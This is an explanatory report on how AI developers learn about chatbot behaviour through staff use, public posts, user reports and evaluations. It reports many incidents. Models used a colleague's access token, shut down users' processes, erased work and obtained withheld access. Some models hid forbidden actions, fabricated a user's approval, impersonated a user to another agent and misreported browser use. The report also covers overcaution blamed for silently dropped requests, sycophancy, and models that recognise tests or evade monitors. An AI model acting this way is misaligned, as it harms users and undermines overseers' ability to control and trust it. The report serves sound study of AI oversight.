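# How AI developers learn how their chatbots behave: staff use, public posts and user reports

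## What a developer needs to know, and where it can look

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that answer questions, write text and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with software tools. A chatbot's developer, the company that trains it and offers it to the public, tests each new version before release and then keeps learning about its behaviour from the people who use it. Behaviour here means how the chatbot acts and speaks, including whether it is honest, what tone it takes, what it refuses and how careful it is with its tools. It does not include abilities such as solving hard maths problems.

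A developer learns what people notice about its chatbot in three ways. Employees use the assistant for their own work, before or after release, and report what they see. People outside the company post about it on social networks and forums. Users also send explicit reports, which range from a thumbs-down on one answer to a bug report with the conversation attached. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Much of it is in accounts the two companies wrote after something had gone wrong.

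### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how the company's models, beginning with GPT-5.1, put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often, a habit that no failing test had revealed. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began looking into the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time. Staff and users both noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and employees saw the creatures at once when they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

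OpenAI does not say how the users' complaints reached it. They could have come through explicit reports, such as a thumbs-down with a comment that the assistant was talking like an old friend, or through public posts. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a Bluesky post from 28 April 2026 by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, about a line that OpenAI had added to the instructions for Codex. Mollick assumed that without the line the model would mention goblins a lot. OpenAI already knew about the fault, since it had written the line, but Mollick guessed it correctly without access to ChatGPT's traffic.

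### Why tests before release leave gaps

Probably nobody would have thought to write a test for goblins in advance, since one goblin in an answer is harmless and the problem was how often they appeared. Much other behaviour is also hard to test for in advance. Unlike a wrong sum, a joke, a compliment or a refusal may be a fault in one conversation and not in another, depending on who asked and why. A developer can write down principles, but can turn them into tests only once somebody has thought of the cases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concedes that, for subtle matters such as tone, tests will sometimes lag behind what the company learns from real use.

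*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists three weaknesses of existing tests: most cover too little, they do not resemble ordinary use, and models can generally recognise them as tests. The third matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass and then misbehave in use. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled real ChatGPT traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and some traditional test sets almost 100% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

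Personalisation makes the problem worse. ChatGPT's memory carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next, so two people can get different behaviour from the same model. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that to test for this, a developer would have to invent personas that cover all normal use, which he considers almost impossible.

Memory is part of the harness, the software that turns a model into a product, which also includes standing instructions, tools and settings. Changes to the harness can alter behaviour even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in spring 2026 to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning. They introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session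 had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. They also added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, which hurt the quality of its code. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface had none of these problems.

The product name in a user's report may not identify the model that wrote the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. When Fable's safeguards block a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead, and Opus 4.8 does the same for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A biologist's complaint about Fable may therefore concern an answer from Opus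 5.

### From a complaint to a fix

For a fault to get fixed, someone has to notice it and tell the developer. The developer then has to pick the report out from the rest, reproduce the fault, find its cause, make a change and check that it worked.

Some faults are very hard for users to notice. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. This had the highest rate of the misaligned behaviours that OpenAI tracked across several models, yet a user who received the right sum had little reason to look further. Employees can miss faults too. InfoQ (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's staff were running a different build of Claude Code from the public one, so they were less likely to encounter the bugs that customers did.

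When a user runs into a problem and leaves without reporting it, the developer cannot always find it by reading the conversation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. The controls protect users, but they also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the faults it describes.

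Reports that do arrive are mixed in with other complaints. The same postmortem covers faults in the systems that serve Claude's answers. One began on 5 August 2025 and at first sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Anthropic could not tell the early complaints from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. By the end of the month two more faults had appeared, with different symptoms on different platforms, and some users were reporting serious problems while others saw none.

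User reports also include interpretations of what happened. In November 2026 the entrepreneur Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research at every stage, and Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports these complaints along with a reply from Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesman. Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and said that some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Both explanations fit the central observation that the assistant dropped something its user had asked for without saying so, but the causes are very different. Users had some reason to suspect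 sabotage, because in June Anthropic had given Fable 5 safeguards that weakened certain answers without telling the user, and had then apologised.

Asking the model to explain itself does not settle such a dispute. Founder Drew Breunig wrote in a blog post, summarised in РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, that the model almost always apologises after a failed session, even when its decision was right. An apology pasted into a complaint is therefore weak evidence, and a log of what the assistant did is much better.

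Next, the developer has to reproduce the fault. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning was slow to reproduce because it affected only stale sessions and because two unrelated internal experiments interfered. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. One of the 2025 faults was even harder to reproduce, since the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The cause of a behaviour may be far from where it appears. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per answer, it mentioned goblins roughly 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. This concentration led OpenAI to a reward signal, a score used in training to make some answers more likely and others less likely. The signal was meant to encourage nerdiness, but it tended to favour answers with creatures in them, and the habit then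 spread beyond that personality.

A fix can come too late or expose another problem. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions, so the company used an instruction in Codex to tell the model to leave them out instead. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem, but removing it exposed a deeper bug.

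The last step, checking, therefore needs counts from before and after the change. OpenAI's weekly figures showed that mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 after the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. Without the GPT-5.5 figures, retiring the personality would have seemed to solve the problem completely.

### Four kinds of systematic evaluation

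Counts of this sort come from systematic evaluation, which measures behavior by a planned procedure on chosen or sampled cases. Developers use it to estimate rates and compare versions. It takes four main forms.

A fixed test set puts the same questions or situations to every version and scores the answers. Petrova and Burden (2026) wrote 904 scenarios for *Pressure Reveals Character*, in six categories including honesty and manipulation, and ran them on 24 models. They used other models as judges, after checking the judges' scores against human ones. Versions are easy to compare this way because only the model changes, but the set covers only what its makers thought of. Anthropic's usual tests showed no harm from the 100-word instruction in Claude Code, but a broader set, run after users had complained, showed a 3% drop on one test.

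In an automated behavioural audit, one model probes another in simulated scenarios and a third scores the transcripts. The probing model can follow up and vary its approach, so an audit can reach situations that nobody scripted line by line. Anthropic uses such audits to compare versions. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document published with a model to describe its testing and known faults, it reported slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Opus 5 and less than in Mythos 5. A serious difficulty is that the model may recognise the test. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers found signs inside the model that it took the situation for a test and that this shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about which way the choices shifted, or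 how far. The objection seems fair, because without that information a reader cannot tell whether the audit makes the model look better than it is.

In an A/B test, a developer gives two versions of a chatbot to randomly chosen groups of users and compares results such as ratings and patterns of use. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be explained by chance comes from the version. But the test detects only differences in what it measures. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in an A/B test, yet it flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

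A developer can also score a sample of real conversations after release. OpenAI now does a version of this before release as well: it takes recent conversations, strips out identifying details, removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write another and scores the result. Researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 or 6.7, though the worst errors were around tenfold. That is accurate enough to be useful because the rates differ so widely. In a related study, the most common kind of failure OpenAI measured was about ten thousand times as frequent as the rarest.

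Random samples can still miss very rare faults. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Finding a fault and counting it

Discovering that a fault exists is a different task from estimating how common it is, and one good example is enough for discovery. One of the 2025 faults at Anthropic occasionally put a Thai word into an answer to an English question, and a single saved conversation showing this would prove that something was broken.

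Prevalence is how often a behaviour occurs among all conversations of a stated kind. To estimate it, a developer divides the number of conversations that show the behaviour by the number it examined, and it has to know how it picked them. The choice of denominator matters a great deal. The fault that sent Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers affected 0.8% of them at first and 16% in the worst hour, while about 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go astray, by Anthropic's figures. All three numbers describe the same fault. A person who sends 45 requests, each with an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, already has a 30% chance of being hit once. (The real pattern was lumpier, since a user whose request had gone to the wrong server tended to be sent back there.)

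Even with a large number of cases, it matters how they were picked. During the Claude Code troubles of 2026, Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude was editing code sooner and researching less. InfoQ observes that her findings closely matched the symptoms Anthropic later explained. Her analysis was excellent for discovering the problem, but it could show how common the problem was among all users only if those sessions resembled everyone else's, which an outsider can't check.

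The danger is selection bias, the error that arises when the cases an observer sees differ from those they don't. Suppose a café serves 1,000 lunches in a week, 20 of them with cold soup. Ten of the customers who got cold soup fill in a comment card, and so do ten of the other 980. Half the cards the owner reads are about cold soup, though only 2% of the lunches had it.

Staff use, public posts and user reports each give a developer an unrepresentative sample of how its chatbot behaves. Employees mostly use the chatbot for the kind of work AI companies do, and Lambert suspects that they miss what the average user sees because they write clever prompts and use newer versions. People who post in public have chosen to write for an audience, and those who press a rating button do so because they feel strongly or are in the habit. Planned tests are also selective, since developers tend to build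 them around faults they already know about. Even OpenAI's sample of real conversations leaves out users who do not allow the company to use their data to improve its models.

Biased sources can still help a developer discover problems, because a single complaint is enough to prompt an investigation. They can also show a trend if the bias stays the same from week to week. In public complaints, the bias often changes. After Schirano's post about sabotage, many users in a Reddit thread said that the same had happened to them. A rise like that may mean that a fault is spreading, or only that people now have a word for something they had been putting up with.

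## Employees using the assistant at work

Employees usually get a new version of a chatbot before anyone else and use it in their own work. Software companies call this dogfooding, from the phrase "eating your own dog food". Accounts usually trace the phrase to a 1988 email in which Microsoft manager Paul Maritz urged a colleague to get more of the company using its own networking software. Before a product reaches customers, employees who depend on it can find faults that nobody thought to test for.

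When a chatbot is slightly too pushy, an employee using it has to decide whether that is a fault and, if so, whether it is worth reporting. Developers therefore do more than wait for complaints after giving employees a new version.

### From a snapshot to a report

Employees start using a model during training, when the developer gives them a snapshot, a copy of the model as it stands at that point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several snapshots that the company released internally late in training. A growing number of staff used them, many for ordinary engineering in Claude Code. Because training continues while employees test a snapshot, their reports can be out of date by the time somebody reads them. Staff who tried early versions of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, complained that its technical prose was so dense that even specialists struggled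 with it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the problem had largely gone by the final version.

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked staff at several points to report anything concerning or surprising, and between requests it collected what they mentioned through informal channels. The two methods probably catch different things. A request can prompt a busy engineer to report something they had noticed and dismissed, while an informal message is more likely to come from someone who still has the session open. Together they produced hundreds of observations, but Anthropic does not say how many people or sessions these came from, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

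Some employees also test the model on purpose. OpenAI's 2025 account of its sycophancy problem describes "vibe checks", in which experts talk with each new model before launch. In April 2025 some of them thought the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. At Anthropic, security specialists tried to get an early snapshot of Mythos Preview to steal the company's model weights, the files of numbers that make up a model, and it refused even under pressure. Talking to a model is also a way to judge its character, which Anthropic says is often hard to capture in formal evaluations. Its card for Mythos Preview includes, for the first time, a collection of outputs that staff found striking, revealing or funny.

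Staff can only report problems they notice, so Anthropic also has a second model read their sessions afterwards and flag actions that look wrong. Researchers then review the flagged cases with help from another model.

### Reckless shortcuts in Opus 4.6

In many of the reports Anthropic describes for Opus 4.6, the model kept going when it should have stopped to ask. When an employee asked it to submit a code change on a site where it was not logged in, it found a colleague's access token and used it, knowing it belonged to someone else. Another time, it thought one of its own processes was broken and shut down everything the user had running on that system. It also erased changes an employee had already made to some code. To make an internal tool do something the tool was clearly not built for, the model turned on a setting whose name included a threat of dismissal for misuse.

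Anthropic still judged Opus 4.6 to be more capable than Opus 4.5 and about as trustworthy in internal use. The company saw no sign of systematic deception.

The automated monitor, which ran on Opus 4.5, read about 10% of the model's actions in staff coding sessions. It found nothing worse than occasional incidents of the kinds staff had reported and weak security settings, such as broad permissions where narrow ones had failed. None of the staff reports Anthropic describes involve such settings.

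How reassuring that is depends on the kind of fault. If the sample was random, a single bad action had a 10% chance of being included, while a fault that recurred in 20 actions had about an 88% chance of appearing at least once. A 10% sample is therefore much more likely to catch a recurring fault than a one-off disaster, though a disaster is what an employee is most likely to report without being asked.

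A monitor can also read a bad action and fail to flag it. In a separate test, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a suspicious side task during normal work without attracting attention, and it did this significantly better than earlier models. Employees do not normally give such instructions, but the result makes a monitor's report that it found no problems somewhat less convincing.

The early staff reports also led Anthropic to build tests of how often the model took unapproved actions. In coding, Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at avoiding destructive actions and following instructions. Someone who had heard only about the employee's lost changes would probably have guessed the opposite. But when the model operated a computer through its windows and buttons, it was notably more likely to work around an obstacle without permission, for instance by making up an email when a task was impossible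 as set. Extra instructions reduced the problem in coding but made no difference when the model worked through windows and buttons. Anthropic changed Claude Code to include a remedy.

### What 24 hours of checks missed

Staff use mattered even more with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company did not use a new model in its internal coding agents, which write and run code on their own, until a team had examined it for 24 hours.

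The team ran about a dozen checks in parallel. It put the model through an automated behavioural audit, replayed a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents, and looked for signs that the model was hiding dangerous abilities. The team found that the model sometimes made up steps it claimed to have completed. But it found no evidence of coherent goals at odds with Anthropic's, and recommended going ahead. Staff got access on 24 February.

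A few dozen significant incidents followed. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, it shut down all the similar evaluations that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. It posted an employee's internal technical material on a public site, which the employee had not wanted. In a number of sessions it searched for login credentials, and in several it obtained access that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In rare cases it did something it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved versions before the final one.

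Anthropic says it did not know how much risk these early versions posed when it first gave them to staff. It had seen the model cheat in loosely similar ways during training, but could not tell how that would carry over to real work. Its regular audits could not easily imitate long sessions on a networked computer, where the incidents happened. The auditing model has difficulty maintaining its simulated world over a very long transcript.

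The 24-hour check had further limits. The worst behaviours were rare, so finding them would have taken many transcripts. For safety, Anthropic had also restricted the model to a small group of testers, who tried it in fewer kinds of situations than the whole company later would. With only a day to work, the team concentrated on the most blatant failures.

Good test results could also mislead, because a model that misbehaves less often can still cause more damage if people trust it with more. Every version of Mythos Preview looked safer than Opus 4.6 on tests that isolated the model's tendencies. The danger came from what it could do when it did misbehave, and from the freedom staff gave it because it was so useful.

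This explanation comes from the company whose checks fell short, but it is fairly unflattering to the company and fits the incidents. It also attributes the discovery to internal use under monitoring, so the discovery was partly due to the software that read the sessions. Small trials with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents, but the partners used the model on a much smaller scale, so the lack of reports is weak evidence about how safe the early versions were.

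When Anthropic learned about the faults this way, the damage fell on its own systems and staff. In response, the company changed the model's training several times, widened its audit and added tests for the same behaviour. It plans to repeat the 24-hour check with future models and to run more of it inside the tools that staff use. The most common theme in staff feedback on the final version was a milder form of the same fault, in which the model kept working on a task when it should have waited for a person.

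### What the monitoring rates mean

Automated review can also measure how often a behavior occurs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored internally. A completion is one response from the model, and a long task contains many. In fewer than 0.001% of completions, the model tried to start other agents with their permission checks turned off.

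In some of these cases, Fable 5.1 made false claims about what a user wanted. One deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user approving it. In another session, a second agent refused to post a code review without hearing from the user directly, so Fable 5.1 started a new agent and gave it instructions in the user's name. Anthropic's permission software blocked that attempt and several others.

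The percentages look tiny partly because they count individual completions, and one task can take many. If a coding task takes 200 completions and incidents occur independently at a rate of one in 10,000 completions, about 2% of such tasks will include an incident. The real rate could be lower, because Anthropic gives only an upper limit. The monitored traffic also mixes real staff work with evaluations, so the figure is not exactly the rate for either.

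These limits are too coarse to rank models. Anthropic also reported fewer than 0.01% for attempts by Mythos Preview to get around restrictions, and either model could have the higher rate. Anthropic does say that Fable 5.1's rate was probably below that of Mythos 5. It also suspects that Fable 5.1 is slightly more prone to distort a user's wishes when it passes instructions to other agents. But the company had changed its internal safeguards and the instructions for those agents in the meantime, and those changes alone might explain the difference.

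The amount of evidence a developer gets this way depends on how much its employees use the model. Many Anthropic employees adopted Mythos Preview. They used Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, so little outside evaluations that monitoring its internal use gave Anthropic less information than usual. Employees have good reason to prefer the strongest model available, but this preference means that a cheaper or weaker model can be released with much less of this kind of testing.

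Other people have also caught behavior that Anthropic's own checks missed. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner testing Fable 5.1 saw it read files it should not have been able to access. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing without anyone noticing. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because the model altered nothing outside the test and did not try to hide its actions.

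### What makes a staff report useful

An employee can explain what they asked for, what they forbade and whose files were involved. In the case of the invented approval, someone who read only the model's account would have thought the user had authorised the deletion. A reader could discover the fault only from the user's memory or a full record of what the user had typed.

When an employee reports something the assistant did, the company usually has a record of the session. Privacy controls restrict engineers' access to customers' conversations, but Anthropic monitors the contents of its internal traffic directly. If a report is vague, someone can read the session, and if the session is unclear, they can ask the employee who ran it.

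Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity during an incident, which they could not do from a screenshot on a social network. Anthropic examined episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview covered up forbidden actions, and found patterns of internal activity associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear.

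Developers can also use staff sessions to build better tests. In its audit of Sonnet 5, Anthropic asked the auditing model to explore continuations of real sessions in which a model had been reckless. The audit also included 86 scenarios that began with real sessions in which a model would have a particularly good chance to undermine the company or its safety work. Developers can then test each new model on situations that a previous one handled badly, without putting another employee's work at risk.

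Another advantage of real work over a test is that the model has less reason to think it is being tested. Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished evaluations from transcripts of real internal use. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, and listed reviews of internal transcripts among the other evidence it uses. Real sessions should become more valuable as models get better at spotting tests.

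### How employees differ from everyone else

The same sessions give a narrow picture of how people use a chatbot. OpenAI's researchers use agents far more for writing research and infrastructure code than for anything else, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Nearly all the faults staff found in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview likewise concern code, credentials or running programs. Employees are well placed to discover that a model deletes the wrong files, but they will see much less of how it talks to someone who has just lost a job.

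OpenAI's researchers are also very heavy users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, about four times the mid-August figure. A tenth of researchers used $23,000 or more a day. Their use is growing faster than that of OpenAI's other teams, according to the company, which is quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*.

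Those sums measure how much computing the researchers' agents consumed, not how many answers a person read, how carefully, or how the model behaved. Heavy use may mean that people watch each session less. By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own, and a growing share of them ran four or more sessions at once, which is more than anyone can follow line by line. Anthropic noticed a similar problem with Mythos Preview. More capable models choose methods that are harder for a casual observer to follow, and people are tempted to check less because the models are reliable. As its models improve, the company therefore has to rely more on automated review of what its employees did not read.

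Employees may also be talking to one another less about their tools. OpenAI reported falling traffic on an internal channel where researchers used to ask colleagues for help, apparently because agents now do much of the debugging. That saves time, but asking a colleague was also a way to find out that someone else had seen the same odd behaviour.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, compares its staff with the public more directly. Among staff, 59% said that a task well suited to AI took a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. It also found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level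 discovery by 2030.

The gap in time saved could come from skill, better tools or more suitable work. It could also come from enthusiasm, since people estimated their own savings. The survey did not ask whether the chatbot was honest or pleasant to deal with, and a forecast about Nobel prizes does not measure how well someone spots a misleading answer. The figures do lend some support to Lambert's suspicion that clever prompts help staff avoid some of the problems other people have.

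Employees know how the model is supposed to behave and how the last version behaved, which helps them notice both faults and changes. Anthropic describes three of the four recurring faults it lists from early versions of Mythos Preview as similar to what it had seen in previous models. But comparison with the last version is a poor way to notice a long-standing fault, because people get used to it, and a new customer may be the first to find it strange.

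Staff may hesitate to send a report that could delay a launch. This is hard to measure because unwritten reports leave no record, but one survey result suggests the worry is reasonable. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. People who value a tool that much may overlook its faults. However, Anthropic's employees sent in hundreds of observations on Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's testers voiced doubts about GPT-4o.

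The public sees only part of what staff report. As an experiment, Anthropic has given a Claude model access to many of its internal discussions and asked whether the draft system card reflects them fairly. For Fable 5.1, the model rated the draft accurate but flagged concerns about what Anthropic had selected, including two observations that the card covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed permission from outside partners to describe them. This check is useful, but Anthropic both trained the reviewer and decided what to publish.

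Employees may move on to a newer model soon after a launch. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that the estimate concerned a later internal model than the one behind Mythos 5.2, which had only just come out. If the company's best-informed users are already working with a later model, they will notice fewer of the faults in the released one.

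The largest difference between staff use and public use is who the users are. Few employees are in acute distress while they work, and none is a young child. Anthropic runs separate planned tests for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. An adult engineer can pretend to be a frightened fourteen-year-old for an afternoon, but is unlikely to write like one or to come back every night for a month.

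Employees are also unlikely to use the assistant in as many languages as the public does. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic interviewed Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. The quality of Claude's answers varies by language, and its behaviour may too. Anthropic separately studied whether Opus 4.6 defers to governments in local languages, a fault that an employee who works only in English would be very unlikely to see.

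Hiring a wider range of people and asking staff to use the chatbot for things other than work would help a little, but a few thousand employees would still not be a representative sample of the public. Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 gives some idea of how much employees can miss. Besides collecting staff reports, the company examined conversations from Claude's website and app that users had rated or that its safety filters had flagged. Common serious problems in these conversations included giving in to improper requests over a long conversation, dropping an opinion as soon as the user disagreed, unprovoked hostility and inflated praise. The published staff reports were about borrowed credentials and lost work. This difference partly reflects how the cases reached Anthropic, not only who was using the model. Still, a company that heard only from its engineers would have little reason to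 look for flattery.

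## What people post about the assistant in public

People complain about chatbots every day on X, Reddit and GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report bugs. One fiction writer objects that Claude will not help with a story about aliens, and a dating company finds preferences missing from its software. People who think of their chatbot as a partner grieve after an update. Such posts can alert a developer to faults that its staff would probably never run into. But a post seldom includes a record of the session, and its author may care more about winning an argument than getting a bug fixed.

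### How a post reaches the developer

Staff at AI companies read and reply to posts on social networks. In August 2024 a Reddit user wrote that Claude had been "dumbed down", and many others agreed. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* quotes the reply from Alex Albert, who worked in developer relations at Anthropic. He wrote that the company had investigated and found no widespread problem, and asked anyone who noticed something specific to press the thumbs-down button under Claude's answer.

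In November 2026 Edwin Arbus, the Anthropic spokesman who denied that Claude sabotages its users, asked one of the accusers for session IDs. He was trying to turn a public post into an explicit report. A screenshot usually leaves out the settings and most of the conversation, which engineers need to reproduce a fault.

Companies also hold question-and-answer sessions with users. The day after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held one on Reddit, where many users asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers.

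Journalists also pass on complaints. In 2025 a reporter asked Anthropic about a wave of posts on Claude's coding. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*, the company answered that it knew of the "community reports", had fixed two bugs and was investigating a third problem. It also said user feedback "across multiple channels" had helped it find and rank the faults. That wording doesn't separate public posts from ratings and bug reports.

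Reporters do not always get a direct answer from developers. During the next wave of complaints, in April 2026, Axios put a question to Anthropic for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), and the company pointed to a post on X by the head of Claude Code. VentureBeat asked whether Anthropic would publish more data to reassure customers and had received no answer when its article appeared.

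Many companies in other industries buy software that collects mentions of their products and sorts them by topic and mood. AI developers could easily do the same for their own models, and presumably they do. Their replies, question sessions and press statements are on record, but there is little public evidence of how a developer counts posts, who reads the counts, or how many complaints it takes to start an investigation.

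### Posts before and after an update

In 2026, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues published *Mourning the loss of AI companions* in Nature Human Behaviour. They collected 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to ChatGPT and to Replika, an AI companion app, and compared the 30 days before a major update with the 30 days after it.

In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, Replika's developer released an update that abruptly removed erotic roleplay, including for adults outside Italy. In August 2025, OpenAI switched ChatGPT to GPT-5, a change it had announced in advance and that reportedly made the chatbot colder and less flattering.

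The team coded each post as positive, neutral or negative and recorded its main emotion, such as anger or sadness. They also looked for explicit statements of loss and mentions of mental health. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some users of each chatbot wrote that it was gone or had turned into someone else. Among posts expressing this loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas notes that these are features of language, not clinical assessments.

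The Replika result is fairly good evidence that the update upset people, because the change was sudden and the reaction followed at once. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, reports that negative posts stayed elevated for close to a month.

These percentages describe posts, but developers want to know about users. Suppose 10 of every 100 people in a forum are unhappy with a chatbot and everyone writes one post a month, so 10% of posts are negative. If an update prompts each unhappy person to write four posts a month while the others still write one, the negative share rises to 31%, although nobody has changed their mind. Posts can also understate unhappiness, because people who are upset enough to leave the app may stop posting about it.

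A comparison of this kind also measures everything else that changed at the same time. When GPT-5 arrived, most users lost access to GPT-4o, so they had reason to be angry even if they didn't mind GPT-5's manner. A Syracuse University researcher studied 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to bring the older model back. About 27% showed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, as The Decoder reports in *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. The researcher concluded that people protested mainly because OpenAI had forced them to switch. A developer who read the posts only for their mood could easily have concluded that GPT-5 needed to be warmer, when keeping GPT-4o available would have resolved much of the complaint.

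For the same reason, the larger rise for Replika does not show how much more attached its users are. The larger rise is consistent with the app's purpose, but the events also differed, because Replika removed a feature without warning, while OpenAI gave notice that it was replacing a model.

Surveys can fill in some of what posts leave out, because the researcher chooses the question and people who would never post can answer it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes several from the same project. Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users consistently rated it below every human relationship they were asked about. When Replika users imagined losing their companion, they expected to be about as disappointed as they would be over a favourite app or car, but they expected to mourn it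 more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more.

The Reddit posts show that some people grieved for GPT-4o, and a developer should take that seriously. But judging by the ChatGPT answer, the typical user does not seem to think of the chatbot as a close friend. De Freitas expects the average person to react in the same direction as the people on Reddit, only less strongly, but the posts cannot test that prediction.

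Other researchers have combined posts with questions to the people who write them. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on more than 41,000 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendisAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, together with a survey of 43 people from such communities and with interviews. A developer could do the same with little effort by writing to people who complain and asking what happened.

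### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

The complaints that Claude sabotages its users' work show both the value and the limits of public posts as evidence. They began on 24 November 2026 with a post by Pietro Schirano, who had done contract work for Anthropic. He also said he had built a tool called DoNotSabotage, which sends research work to models from OpenAI or Google instead of Claude. The post had nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026).

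Three days later a pixel artist who posts as Astropulse compared two image models. The one Claude had helped him build still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean pictures after 4,000. He wrote that he had been sceptical of the sabotage posts until he tried this, and that Claude had ignored explicit instructions and built something different from what it described.

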